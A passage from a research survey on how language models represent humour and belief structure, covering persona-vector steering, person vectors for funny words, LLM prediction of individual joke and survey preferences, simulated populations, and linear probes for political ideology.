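Without steering, gpt-oss-20b already had an average humour score of at least 70 out of 100. Steering with the humour vector at the greatest strength lowered that score by 27.4 points, the largest fall for any trait.

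The prompts may partly explain this result. Zeng and colleagues' example of a humour prompt is "Tell me a joke". A model can answer this with a joke just by following the instruction, whatever its disposition, so its score has little room to rise. Strong steering can also damage the writing. The 27.4 points are the difference between no steering and the strongest steering, averaged over several layers, so humour may have increased at moderate strengths or at particular layers.

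A related trait in the same model responded very differently to steering. Zeng and colleagues also tested a "creative/playful" style of teaching, which includes games and silly examples, on questions a schoolchild might ask, such as how to remember the order of the planets. Steering raised this trait by 39.8 points. gpt-oss-20b can evidently become more playful when the question allows it, which makes it less likely that the model has no direction for humour.

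The experiment is inconclusive. Zeng and colleagues did not steer with random vectors, so general damage to the text could explain the fall. They also used gpt-oss-20b to score its own jokes.

### Causal evidence

There is much less causal evidence for humour than for sentiment. Tigges and colleagues changed how models classified real film reviews by patching or removing a sentiment direction. None of the humour studies above includes a comparable test of humour recognition. The persona vectors change how a model writes, but neither Moskvoretskii and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues tested whether they also affect its ability to recognise a joke.

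A sparse autoencoder feature labelled "humour" would not be enough evidence either. Another language model often writes these labels. If most of the texts that activate the feature are riddles, the labels "jokes" and "questions with short answers" fit them equally well. The altered puns would help to decide between these labels because they keep the form of a joke without the second meaning.

The same puns would suit activation patching. Suppose a model processes the pun "I bought a boat because it was for sail" and the serious sentence "I bought a boat because it was for racing". Its activations are identical for both sentences until the last word. An experimenter could replace the activation at "racing" with the one at "sail", one layer at a time, and check whether the model now classifies the serious sentence as a joke.

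A probe could also test whether the model represents "sale" when it reaches "sail". This needs a control, because the words "it was for" already make "sale" a likely continuation. If the probe detects "sale" just as strongly at "racing", it has only picked up the model's prediction of the next word. A stronger signal at "sail" would suggest that the pun had activated the second meaning. The experimenter would still have to remove that signal to test whether the model needs it to recognise the joke.

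## Can one person's sense of humour be represented?

Most of the labels in the previous section came from averaged ratings or a judge model. Representing one person's taste requires that person's own ratings. *Humor in Word Embeddings* (Gultchin, Patterson and colleagues, 2019) collected ratings from individuals and turned them into a vector for each person. The study used single words instead of jokes, because people consistently find some words, such as "nincompoops", funnier than others.

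### A direction for funny words

A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, learned from a large collection of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Gultchin and colleagues used four 300-dimensional embeddings trained on news or web text.

Engelthaler and Hills published mean humour ratings for 4,997 words in 2017, with about 35 people rating each word from 1 to 5. Gultchin and colleagues began by fitting a linear regression that predicts a word's mean rating from its vector. On words left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.68 to 0.73, depending on the embedding. A direction in the embedding therefore predicts average word humour, but it explains only about half of the variation (0.73² = 53%).

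To study individuals, the researchers ran their own online survey. They showed people random groups of six from a list of 120,000 common words and phrases and asked for the funniest in each group. Nobody chose 80,062 of them. Two rounds of this left 216 favourites, including "kerfuffle" and "higgledy piggledy". Then 1,678 people in the United States each saw all 216 in 36 groups of six. They picked one word from each group, then six from those 36, and finally the single funniest.

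The researchers also tested six features suggested by theories of humour. Incongruity theory suggests that words are funny if they sound odd or join unrelated things, as "hippocampus" seems to join "hippo" and "campus". Insults come from superiority theory, in which people laugh at others' expense. Sexual and scatological words come from relief theory, in which laughter releases tension about taboos. The sixth feature was very informal language. At least eight people judged each of 1,500 words on each feature.

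All six features correlated with humour ratings, and a funny sound correlated most strongly. Linear regression on the Google News embedding predicted informality and insults with correlations above 0.5, but it predicted the joining of unrelated things with a correlation only slightly above 0.2. An embedding that also used parts of words did better on that feature, presumably because it could detect the "hippo" in "hippocampus". The same method also predicted a word's length with a correlation of 0.52, so these correlations are not specific to humour.

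### Averaging the words a person finds funny

Gultchin and colleagues average the vectors of the words a person finds funny and use the average to represent that person's sense of humour. If the method works, new words near this average should be funnier to that person than to someone with a different vector.

In a simplified example with two dimensions, the first coordinate measures how rude a word is and the second how funny it sounds. Anna likes "razzmatazz" (0, 4) and "skedaddle" (2, 4), so her vector is their average, (1, 4). Ben likes "schmuck" (5, 1) and "crapola" (3, 1), so his is (4, 1). Neither has rated the three words below.

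| New word | Vector | Squared distance from Anna | Squared distance from Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| hullaballoo | (1, 5) | 1 | 25 |
| nincompoops | (4, 4) | 9 | 9 |
| twerps | (5, 2) | 20 | 2 |

Suppose one of the two chose "hullaballoo" as the funniest word and the other chose "twerps". Assigning "hullaballoo" to Anna and "twerps" to Ben gives a total squared distance of 1 + 2 = 3. The opposite assignment gives 20 + 25 = 45, so the method uses the first.

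There is a shortcut. If r₁ and r₂ are the two people's vectors and v₁ and v₂ are the vectors of the two words, the first word goes to the first person whenever

(r₁ − r₂)·(v₁ − v₂) > 0.

In the example, r₁ − r₂ is (−3, 3). Multiplying each word's vector by this one gives "hullaballoo" a score of 12, "nincompoops" 0 and "twerps" −9. Anna gets the higher-scoring word in each pair, so "nincompoops" goes to her if the other word is "twerps", but to Ben if it is "hullaballoo". Subtracting one person's vector from the other's cancels anything their tastes have in common, so the method predicts how Anna and Ben differ, but not whether either of them would laugh.

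### How well it works

Gultchin and colleagues tested this on pairs of people from their study. They took the word each person found funniest and kept only pairs in which neither person had picked the other's favourite, even in the first round. The method then had to match the two favourites to the two people, using only their other choices. Guessing would be right half the time, and the paper gives no other baseline.

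| Words used for each person | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| 35 words, with no overlap between the two people | 78.1% |
| 35 words | 68.2% |
| 5 words | 65.0% |

The first row covers only 1,004 pairs with unusually different tastes, while the other two cover 818,790 pairs. Using five words instead of 35 lowers the result by only about three percentage points, but those five are the person's favourites after the funniest word, so they are probably more informative than the rest.

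About 60% of all pairs met the condition for the test, which the researchers take as a sign of how much people's tastes differ. If people's choices were unrelated, the figure would be (5/6)² = 69%, because each person leaves out 180 of the 216 words in the first round. Their choices therefore overlapped only a little more than they would by chance. Part of the difference between people is noise, because two words that someone finds funny may land in the same group of six, and only one can go through.

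The researchers also sorted the raters into five clusters by their vectors. One cluster favoured words that sound funny, such as "gobbledegook", and another favoured words with sexual connotations. The first was 70% female and the second 35%, compared with 53% overall. The researchers had not used gender to form the clusters. A third cluster, which liked insults and scatological words, was older than average. None of 10 million random regroupings of the raters produced differences as large as these.

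Some of the 68.2% may therefore reflect the taste of a group. A stricter baseline would be the average vector of people of the same age and gender. Gultchin and colleagues do not make this comparison, so it is unclear how much of a person's vector is specific to that person.

### From words to jokes

Single words leave out most of what makes jokes funny. A static embedding gives "hit" the same vector in a pun as in a police report, so it cannot represent a second meaning that depends on the rest of the sentence. Averaging can misrepresent a person with two tastes. Someone who likes very rude words at (5, 0) and very silly ones at (0, 5) gets the vector (2.5, 2.5), which is closest to words that are mildly rude and mildly silly. The method also needs ratings from each person, and it ignores what the person dislikes.

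The activations of a large language model could remove the first limit, because they depend on context. Nobody appears to have published a study that repeats the person-vector step with activations. In August 2026, De Ponte described the step only as work with word embeddings. An experimenter could subtract the mean activation for jokes one person dislikes from the mean for jokes they like, then test the resulting direction on new jokes. The direction would be shown to be personal only if it predicted that person's ratings better than a direction built from everyone's ratings. As the previous section explained, it is still uncertain whether models have a humour direction of any kind.

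### Do models choose what people choose?

Research on newer models has looked at their choices instead of their activations. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) used Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players fill a blank in a sentence with the funniest of several cards. They took 4,947 rounds that people had played online, each with ten cards to choose from, and gave every round twice to five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2.

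The models chose the player's card in 13–18% of rounds, compared with 10% for guessing. Ignoring the sentence and always choosing the card that had won most often in other games was right 19.1% of the time. This baseline had an advantage because it drew on 84,110 rounds of human play, while the models had no examples and no information about the player. The prompt also asked for the funniest card, not the player's likely choice.

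It is hard to say whether 18% is low, because only one person played each round. If two players would choose the same card only 20% of the time, 18% would be nearly as good as another person could do. Fettach and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot settle this with their data.

The models agreed with one another on 21–45% of rounds, more often than they agreed with the players. They shared some preferences that had little to do with the sentence. Four of the five models chose cards about bodily functions 31–40% of the time, compared with 21% for people. The researchers found no clear sign that the models matched some demographic groups better than others, but 824 identified players were too few to detect small differences.

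Models can do much better when the target is the combined judgement of many people. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fine-tuned GPT-4o beat the best human expert at ranking cartoon captions from the *New Yorker*. *Oogiri-Master* (Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models approached human performance at predicting judgements of Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give witty answers to a prompt.

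### Whose taste do the models have?

Agreement with a crowd can hide large differences within it. *個別選好の異質性を考慮した大喜利ユーモア選好要因の分析* (2026), a Japanese conference paper by much the same team and not peer reviewed, grouped 276 regular voters on an Oogiri website into seven clusters by their voting histories and estimated which features each cluster preferred. Self-deprecating answers had a weight of −0.61 in one cluster and +0.61 in another, so a single weight for everyone would be badly wrong for at least one of those clusters. But the clusters overlapped heavily, and their boundaries are partly arbitrary.

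The team then estimated the same weights for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' weights correlated negatively with those of all voters together (−0.36 to −0.22) but positively with those of the smallest cluster, which had 25 people (0.39 to 0.57). A persona prompt describing a 45-year-old woman raised Gemini's correlation with that cluster from 0.39 to 0.63. The researchers don't know who the 25 people are, so the increase does not show that the persona described them accurately.

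Persona prompts improved accuracy less on the *New Yorker* captions. The best of the nine prompts, which described a female lawyer, raised it by about three points to 76.5%.

Examples of a judge's choices may be more informative than a description of the judge. Winter and Lakhany (2026), in *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity*, had Claude Opus 4.5 predict which of two cards GPT-4o would find funnier. They used only cases in which the two models consistently preferred opposite cards, so Claude's own preference matched GPT-4o's in only 0.7% of cases. Accuracy rose to 25.9% when the prompt named GPT-4o as the judge, to 72.8% when it included 97 of GPT-4o's earlier choices, and to 82.3% when it also included GPT-4o's reasons.

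These results may overstate how well Claude modelled GPT-4o's taste. The two models disagreed in every case, so Claude could have scored about 99% by choosing the card it did not prefer. The 97 examples could have taught it to do that some of the time. Also, the judge was a model with stable preferences, and people may be harder to predict.

### Modelling an audience

*SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a joke-writing contest in SemEval-2026, a set of language technology competitions. Systems had to write jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese to fit a news headline or a pair of unusual words, and people chose the funnier of two jokes. The organisers planned to let anyone on the internet vote, so the teams could not know their audience in advance.

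Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, treated choosing a joke for the audience as the main difficulty. Their system generated 50 candidates for each task and picked one using a model of readers' preferences. To build this model, they had a language model compare pairs of jokes on 17 features, such as a clear punchline or dark humour. They then fitted a regression to people's votes to find which features tended to win. The system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish.

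The preference model correctly predicted 64–83% of votes from the source it was trained on, but only 51–72% of votes from other sources. When trained on Reddit votes, for instance, it was right 83% of the time on Reddit and 51–52% of the time elsewhere, barely better than guessing. Some of this drop may be due to the jokes rather than the voters, because both differed between sources.

The data here still reflect the taste of a group rather than one person. The researchers' own website collected 2,543 comparisons in 391 sessions, an average of about 6.5 per session, which is very few for learning one visitor's taste.

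### How much people disagree

In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) asked three people to choose the funnier joke in each of 60 pairs. All three agreed on 31.7% of the pairs. Random votes would be unanimous 25% of the time (2 × ½³), so with only 60 pairs, this result is compatible with no agreement beyond chance, even though Ajayi and Mitra had selected the three partly for agreeing with others in a qualifying test. A judge model matched the majority on 35 pairs (58.3%), about five more than guessing would, though Ajayi and Mitra call this well above chance.

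They also report moderate agreement among the people and the judge model together, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41. Alpha is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their other figures imply an alpha below 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with the reported value.

Many of these pairs compared two good jokes, which makes agreement less likely. Tikhonov and Ivanov cite moderate agreement in a dataset about puns (a kappa of about 0.49, on a similar scale). People may agree more about whether something is a pun than about which joke is funnier.

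Disagreement limits how well any single funniness score can predict individuals. When three people are not unanimous, one of the three possible pairings still agrees, so two of Ajayi and Mitra's judges agreed on average in

0.317 + 0.683/3 = 54.5%

of cases. Suppose that 65% of people prefer the first joke in every pair and 35% the second. Two random people then agree with probability 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5%, the same as in the study. A single score has to rank one joke above the other for everyone. Even if it always favours the majority's joke, it matches a given person's choice only 65% of the time. If the split varies between pairs but overall agreement stays the same, this limit can only fall.

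Tikhonov and Ivanov suggest treating each label as a sample from a distribution of preferences. A model could then predict the 65–35 split correctly, but it would still need information about a person to predict which side they are on.

A score for each person can exceed the limit only if that person's choices are consistent. Some disagreement comes from people who hardly care which joke wins and might choose differently the next day. Asking the same people twice would show how much of the disagreement is noise of this kind. It cannot all be noise, since Gultchin and colleagues could partly predict people's favourite words from their other choices.

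## Do language models encode which beliefs go together?

A person's opinion on one issue can predict their opinions on others. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used the term "constraint" for how well one opinion predicts others. In his example, an American who opposes expanding Social Security, the state pension programme, probably also opposes federal aid to education and steeply progressive income taxes.

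Converse distinguished this static constraint from dynamic constraint, where a change in one belief requires a change in another. Suppose a voter likes both a policy and the party that supports it. If the party turns against the policy, the voter may change their mind about either one. A correlation between the two attitudes across many voters does not show which one will change.

### Why beliefs go together

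Logical implication is the simplest cause of constraint, but Converse thought it mattered least. It is contradictory to want the government to spend more, collect less tax and improve its budget balance. Yet he noted that American adults who wanted more welfare services tended to be keener on tax cuts.

Group membership also makes beliefs correlate. People in the same social position have similar interests and information, so they often arrive at the same opinions on several issues, even if those opinions don't influence each other.

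Social contact spreads opinions in bundles. According to Converse, very few people work out a whole system of beliefs, and everyone else learns from them which beliefs go together. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, add that people absorb the norms of their families and communities and seek out others who agree with them. Converse also described a psychological cause, which is that a broad value, such as a belief in the survival of the fittest, can link many opinions without logically implying any of them.

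People can learn that two beliefs go together without learning why. Converse expected most Americans of his time to know that "Communists are atheists", but he doubted that more than a quarter would try to explain the connection. A language model could learn the same kind of knowledge from text, and that may be enough to predict survey answers.

### Politicians and voters

Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a national sample of the public on seven issues. The table shows the average strength of the associations, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

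| Association | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between domestic and foreign issues | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between issues and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The candidates' views on domestic and foreign policy were slightly more connected to each other than the public's views were within either area. The gap was far larger for some pairs of issues, such as employment and federal housing, where opinions had an association of 0.59 among candidates and 0.08 among the public. Coppock and Green (2022) describe the weak correlations among the public as Converse's evidence that the public's belief systems are fragmented and narrow.

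Part of the gap may come from careless answers, since random errors weaken any correlation. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) cites later studies that attribute some of the apparent instability of public opinion to measurement error.

How strongly beliefs go together therefore depends on who holds them. People keenly interested in politics probably write a large share of political text, so a model trained on it may learn a belief structure closer to the candidates' than to the public's.

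### A space built from debate votes

In *A semantic embedding space based on large language models* (2024), Byunghwee Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues set out to build a belief space, in which beliefs that the same people often hold lie close together. This is not the Lee who surveyed the linear representation hypothesis. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in 2025.

Their data, from 2007 to 2018, came from Debate.org, a website where two users argued for and against a proposition and other users voted. The researchers dropped ties and had GPT-4 remove titles that do not express a belief, such as "Rap battle". This left nearly 200,000 votes by 40,280 people on 59,986 propositions, or about five votes per person, though some people took part in more than 100 debates.

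They turned each vote into a sentence. A vote for "Abortion is morally justified" became "I agree with the following: Abortion is morally justified", and a vote against it became the same sentence with "disagree". They then used Sentence-BERT to encode each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors.

The next step was contrastive fine-tuning, which teaches the encoder from comparisons between beliefs. Each training example has three parts:

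- The *anchor* is any belief, such as agreement that abortion is morally justified.
- The *positive example* is another belief of people who hold the anchor, such as agreement that same-sex marriage should be legal.
- The *negative example* is the opposite of the anchor, or another belief of people who hold that opposite.

If d₊ is the distance from the anchor to the positive example and d₋ the distance to the negative one, training reduces the loss

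L = max(d₊ − d₋ + 5, 0).

For example, if d₊ = 10 and d₋ = 12, the loss is 3. The loss reaches zero once the negative example is at least 5 units farther away than the positive one. The more people hold two beliefs together, the more often the pair serves as a positive example. The same pair can also serve as a negative example when someone holds one belief and rejects the other, so the encoder learns degrees of closeness.

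On the two main axes of the resulting space, the beliefs together form a single bell-shaped cloud, but those about God split into two clusters, as do those about abortion. Belief in God and opposition to abortion lie mostly on one side of the first axis, with disbelief and support for abortion rights on the other. Opinions about PlayStation split along the second axis, and those about *Harry Potter* and *Twilight* split in the plane of the third and fourth. Beliefs about broad topics such as education show no clear split.

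Lee and colleagues represented each person by the average of that person's belief vectors. The first axis separated Republicans from Democrats and Christians from atheists, although the encoder had learned only from votes, not from users' self-reported party or religion. Across 48 major issues, the distance between an issue's self-reported supporters and opponents correlated at 0.63 with how much the two parties disagreed about it. Gay marriage divided people most, while smoking bans and free trade divided them much less.

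### Choosing the nearer belief

To predict a person's vote in a new debate, the method picks whichever vector, the one for agreeing or the one for disagreeing, is closer to the person's average vector. In an invented two-dimensional example, Nora believes in God (2, 0), opposes abortion (3, 1) and wants prayer in schools (4, 2), so her average is (3, 1). She then encounters two new debates.

| New debate | Agree | Disagree | Distance to "agree" | Distance to "disagree" | Prediction |
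|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay marriage should be legal | (−2, 1) | (3, 3) | 5 | 2 | Disagree |
| Batman could beat Spiderman | (−1, 1) | (3, 6) | 4 | 5 | Agree |

The second prediction is much less certain, because both positions are far from Nora's known beliefs and almost equally far.

As with tastes in humour, an average can misrepresent someone whose beliefs lie far apart. Lee and colleagues found that predictions were less accurate for people whose beliefs were more widely spread.

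They tested the method on debates they had left out of the fine-tuning. Macro F1 in the table below is the average of the F1 scores for "agree" and "disagree", so a method that always gives the same answer scores badly.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Sentence-BERT | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Original Sentence-BERT | 56.5% | 52.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, with the person's earlier beliefs in the prompt | 53.7% | 37.1% |
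| Always choosing the more common side | 53.2% | 34.7% |
| Guessing | 49.9% | 49.9% |

An accuracy of 59% is modest, less than six points better than always choosing the more common side. Predictions improved with the number of known votes, and they were better for religion and philosophy than for sports and games. The macro F1 was 59.9% when the researchers left out all political debates, so the method does not depend on partisan issues. It fell to 56.6% when they tested the method on people whose votes were not used in the fine-tuning.

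Llama 2's low F1 suggests that it gave the same answer nearly every time. The model is from 2023, and about 15% of the cases did not fit into its context window, so its result is weak evidence of what newer models can do.

### What the original encoder contributed

The fine-tuning data recorded who believes what, so the fine-tuned space can't show that a model learns belief structure from ordinary text. The original encoder provides better evidence, and its space looked very different. Beliefs formed two clusters by whether the sentence began with "I agree" or "I disagree", whatever the topic. People's average vectors did not clearly separate by party or religion.

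Lee and colleagues also tested how often each encoder placed the positive example closer to the anchor than the negative one. On new debates, the fine-tuned encoder was right 67.4% of the time and the original 37.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The original probably did worse than guessing because the negative example was often the anchor's opposite, which differs from it by a single word. On the debates used for fine-tuning, the fine-tuned encoder scored 94.6%, so much of what it learned did not carry over to new debates.

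How much of the success in predicting votes can be attributed to the original encoder depends on the measure. Its accuracy was 3.3 points higher than always choosing the more common side would give, more than half of the fine-tuned encoder's 5.8-point advantage. Its macro F1 was only 2.8 points above guessing, compared with 9.1 for the fine-tuned encoder.

Even this small advantage may have little to do with belief structure. In a space that separates "I agree" from "I disagree", someone who has mostly agreed with earlier propositions lies closer to agreeing with the next one, whatever it is about. A baseline that repeats each person's usual answer would test this explanation, but the comparison does not include one.

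Pretraining still gave the encoder useful information about what the propositions mean, although most of the information about which beliefs go together came from the votes. For comparison, the researchers built a network from the votes alone by linking beliefs that the same people held. This network scattered beliefs about God and abortion across different communities, and it could not place a proposition that nobody had voted on. The encoder can place such a proposition based on how closely its wording resembles that of others.

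### Distance as dissonance

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when new information or a new belief conflicts with what they already believe. Lee and colleagues propose to estimate it from the distance between a person and a belief. Their measure of relative dissonance compares the distances to the farther and the nearer of two opposed beliefs:

d* = (d_max − d_min) / d_min.

For Nora, this gives (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5 for gay marriage and (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25 for Batman.

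In the debate data, people chose the nearer belief about half the time when d* was close to 0 and almost always when it was around 1.5. In between, the probability rose roughly linearly, as about 0.5 + d*/3. This formula gives Nora about a 58% chance of siding with Batman. It also implies that an overall accuracy of 59% corresponds to an average d* of about 0.27, so most votes were much closer to the Batman case than to the gay marriage one.

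The line was much the same for Democrats and Republicans, and for Christians and atheists. A topic's average relative dissonance (d*) also correlated at 0.92 with its prediction score, which explains why some topics are easier to predict than others.

These results make d* a good guide to how far to trust a prediction, but they do not show that people chose the nearer belief to avoid discomfort. The study did not measure discomfort, and the researchers say they use "dissonance" broadly, to mean distance. The beliefs were also new only to the encoder. A real Nora might have opposed gay marriage for years before she voted on it, and her church could have shaped both that view and her view of abortion.

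### Asking a model directly

Ma and Powell tested a model without fine-tuning it on their data. They first asked 376 American adults how much they agreed with 64 statements on a wide range of social topics. Some answers on different topics were correlated. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society (r = 0.58).

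The researchers then told GPT-4o how a person had answered one statement and asked it to predict that person's answer to another. They did this for every pair of statements, giving each of the five possible answers in turn, which took 20,160 prompts. For each pair, they computed the correlation between the answers they had given GPT-4o and those it predicted. Across all pairs, these correlations matched the human ones well (r = 0.77).

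Similar wording explains little of this success, since the match was still 0.72 among pairs with very different wording. GPT-4o did rely on wording to some extent, though. It usually overestimated associations that were weaker than the similarity of the statements suggested, and underestimated those that were stronger.

GPT-4o's correlations were also far too extreme. The human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, while many of GPT-4o's were close to −1 or 1. The method probably accounts for part of this, because each correlation is calculated from just five predictions. If GPT-4o predicts 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 for people who answered the first statement with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 0.95, even though the prediction moves only from 2 to 4. People who give the same answer to one statement differ on the other, which lowers the correlation, but GPT-4o gave a single prediction for all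 of them. Its correlations are therefore more useful for identifying strong associations than for measuring their strength.

GPT-4o could also predict individual answers from dissimilar statements. Given a person's answers to eight of them, it chose the right one of five options for another statement 41.9% of the time, compared with 29.4% for chance. A statistical model trained on the human answers reached 45.5% using the same eight answers. With eight similar statements, GPT-4o reached 45.2% and the trained model 49.6%. In both cases, GPT-4o achieved about 78% of the trained model's advantage over chance. The researchers had used the human data to pick the most informative dissimilar statements, which gave GPT-4o some help.

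### Simulated people are too consistent

Bang and colleagues looked for constraint in whole simulated populations. They gave three models from 2026 the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to US surveys, and had the models answer the surveys as those people. They sampled each answer from the model's probabilities, so simulated people with the same profile could give different answers, which GPT-4o's single predictions did not allow.

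The simulated populations were still too consistent. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in the human samples, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on every measure, though it answered all of a person's questions at once, which may have encouraged consistency.

Bang and colleagues compare the simulated public to a population of ideologues. One would expect this resemblance if models learned belief structure mainly from politically engaged writers, but the prompts could also be responsible. Each prompt states the person's party and ideology, and a model may base every answer on them. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) examines the related question of whether demographic details or a person's earlier opinions are more useful.

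The excess also appears outside politics. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026), models simulated people's reactions to misinformation and overstated how closely believing a false claim goes with sharing it. Regressions also explained far more of the variation in simulated answers than in human ones.

Making simulated people's answers more random lowers the correlations between their opinions, but only by making each person less consistent. Suppose two opinions correlate at 0.40 in the simulation and 0.20 in humans. If each simulated answer has a 30% chance of being replaced by a random one, the correlation falls to 0.7² × 0.40 = 0.196, almost exactly the human value. But if the simulated people used to repeat every answer when asked twice, their first and second answers now correlate at only 0.7² = 0.49. Bang and colleagues found that when they added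 variety to Qwen's answers in the usual ways, such as a higher sampling temperature or an instruction to avoid stereotypes, the answers were only 33–59% as stable as those of real people over ten days.

Their solution gives each simulated person fixed disagreements with their party, and gives more of them to people who follow politics less. In the same test, this brought the correlations between unrelated issues close to the human level and kept answers 95% as stable as people's. The researchers supplied these disagreements and adjusted the answers to match published survey totals, so the improvement does not mean that Qwen already contained the right belief structure.

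### When beliefs change

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their answers as people do. In an earlier experiment, people rated how much they believed a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings, and could then revise their own. The researchers put 12 open models through the same steps in place of 341 of these people. Each model received a person's demographic details and personality scores, but none of their other beliefs.

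Even the best model's initial ratings correlated at only 0.31 with those of the people it was simulating. Models that reason before answering tended to disagree with the statements more than people did. Two thirds of the statements were false, so these models may have been rating whether the statements were true instead of predicting the person's opinion.

Proma and colleagues measured social influence by correlating the change from the first rating to the second with the gap between the first rating and the others' average. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, ranging from 0.34 to 0.55. For eight of those 11 models, the difference from people was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that models conform more than people do.

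However, the measure also rises when answers are inconsistent, because the first rating is part of both differences. If everyone saw the same average and gave a fresh random rating each time, the correlation would be about 0.7 even without any influence. The models saw their own first rating before giving the second, so they were not answering at random. But the researchers set the sampling temperature to 1.2 to make the responses more varied, which could account for some of the apparent conformity.

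The experiment also doesn't test Converse's dynamic constraint, since it follows one belief at a time. Testing it would require changing someone's mind about one issue and checking whether their other opinions change too. Correlations across people can't replace such a test. Views on climate change and guns may go together because of group membership, in which case persuading someone about the climate could leave their view of guns unchanged.

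### Knowing the pattern or storing it as geometry

GPT-4o's predictions are good evidence that it has learned which attitudes go together, but they don't show how it stores this knowledge. It might represent related opinions as nearby vectors. Or it might infer from one answer that the person is probably liberal and then predict a typical liberal view on guns, which wouldn't require the two opinions' vectors to be any particular distance apart. Finding nearby vectors wouldn't be enough to confirm the first explanation, because statements with similar wording also tend to have nearby vectors.

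Each of the two main studies provides only part of the evidence. Lee and colleagues found a geometry of beliefs, but most of it came from fine-tuning their model on votes. Ma and Powell examined only the answers of a model that had no such fine-tuning.

Experiments with stories suggest how to combine the two. Bigelow and colleagues read a map of emotions from a model's activations and used the distances on it to predict the side effects of steering. The "beliefs" on that map are the model's estimates of a story's qualities, such as how sad it is, and not opinions that people tend to hold together.

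A similar experiment on attitudes could start with pairs of statements that share little wording but whose answers correlate across people. Researchers would check whether distances between the statements' activations in an unmodified model match the human correlations. They would then steer the model towards one opinion and measure whether its predictions for the others shift in proportion. A single left–right direction could produce much of this pattern, so the test should include issues that fit that scale poorly. Smoking bans and affirmative action would be good candidates because supporters and opponents of each were hard to separate along the main axis of the debate space.

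## Is political viewpoint a direction inside the model?

The simplest way for a model to store which political opinions go together would be a single direction from left to right. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for such a direction in Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, three open chat models with 7 billion parameters each. They needed people whose political positions were already known, so they chose members of the US Congress.

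### What a roll-call score measures

Political scientists use roll-call votes, the record of how each member voted on each bill, to place members on a scale. They assume that people who usually vote together have similar ideologies. In an invented example, four members vote on three bills.

| Member | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Bill 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | Yes |
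| D | No | No | No |

If the members stand in a line from A to D, each bill divides the line at one point, with every "yes" on A's side. Four positions and three dividing points reproduce all 12 votes. A fifth member who votes yes, no and yes doesn't fit anywhere on the line, so we have to treat one of those votes as an error or add a second dimension.

DW-NOMINATE, the score that Kim and colleagues used, applies this idea to real votes with a statistical model. *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) explains that the score has two dimensions. The first runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the second captures other divisions, such as regional or racial ones. Kim and colleagues used only the first.

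The score describes how members vote compared with their colleagues, but not why. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that a small number of dimensions can reflect the voting environment rather than members' preferences. If party leaders punish dissent, for example, members who privately disagree will have similar scores.

### Reading the score from attention heads

Kim and colleagues asked each model for a statement by a named politician and supplied the start of the answer, such as "In 2019, Rand Paul said that". They did this for 552 people who served in the Congress of 2019–2021 or as president. For each model, they trained a separate linear probe on the activations of each of its 1,024 attention heads. They trained the probes on half of the politicians, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

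They measured success with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical.

| Model | Best head, linear probe | Best head, non-linear probe | 32 best heads combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.870 |
| Mistral | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.864 |
| Vicuna | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.885 |

Non-linear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, as expected if the model represents the score as a direction. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, even the best head reached only about 0.15, so the original result can't be explained by chance from trying 1,024 probes.

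However, most of a correlation of 0.85 could come from recognising a politician's party. Suppose that the parties are equal in size and every Republican has a higher score than every Democrat, which is roughly true of this Congress. A probe that ranked all Republicans above all Democrats, but ordered the members of each party at random, would already reach 0.75. If its rankings within each party had a correlation of w with the true ones, the overall correlation would be

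0.75 + 0.25w.

A value of 0.85 therefore corresponds to a w of 0.4, and Vicuna's value of 0.885 to a w of 0.54. The probes seem to distinguish moderates from radicals in the same party, but much less accurately than they distinguish the parties.

### News outlets and steering

Kim and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining, on 400 US news outlets. They asked the models for a statement from each outlet and compared the predictions of the 32 best heads with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, which has politically balanced groups of analysts score articles for slant. The correlations were 0.798 for Llama 2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna.

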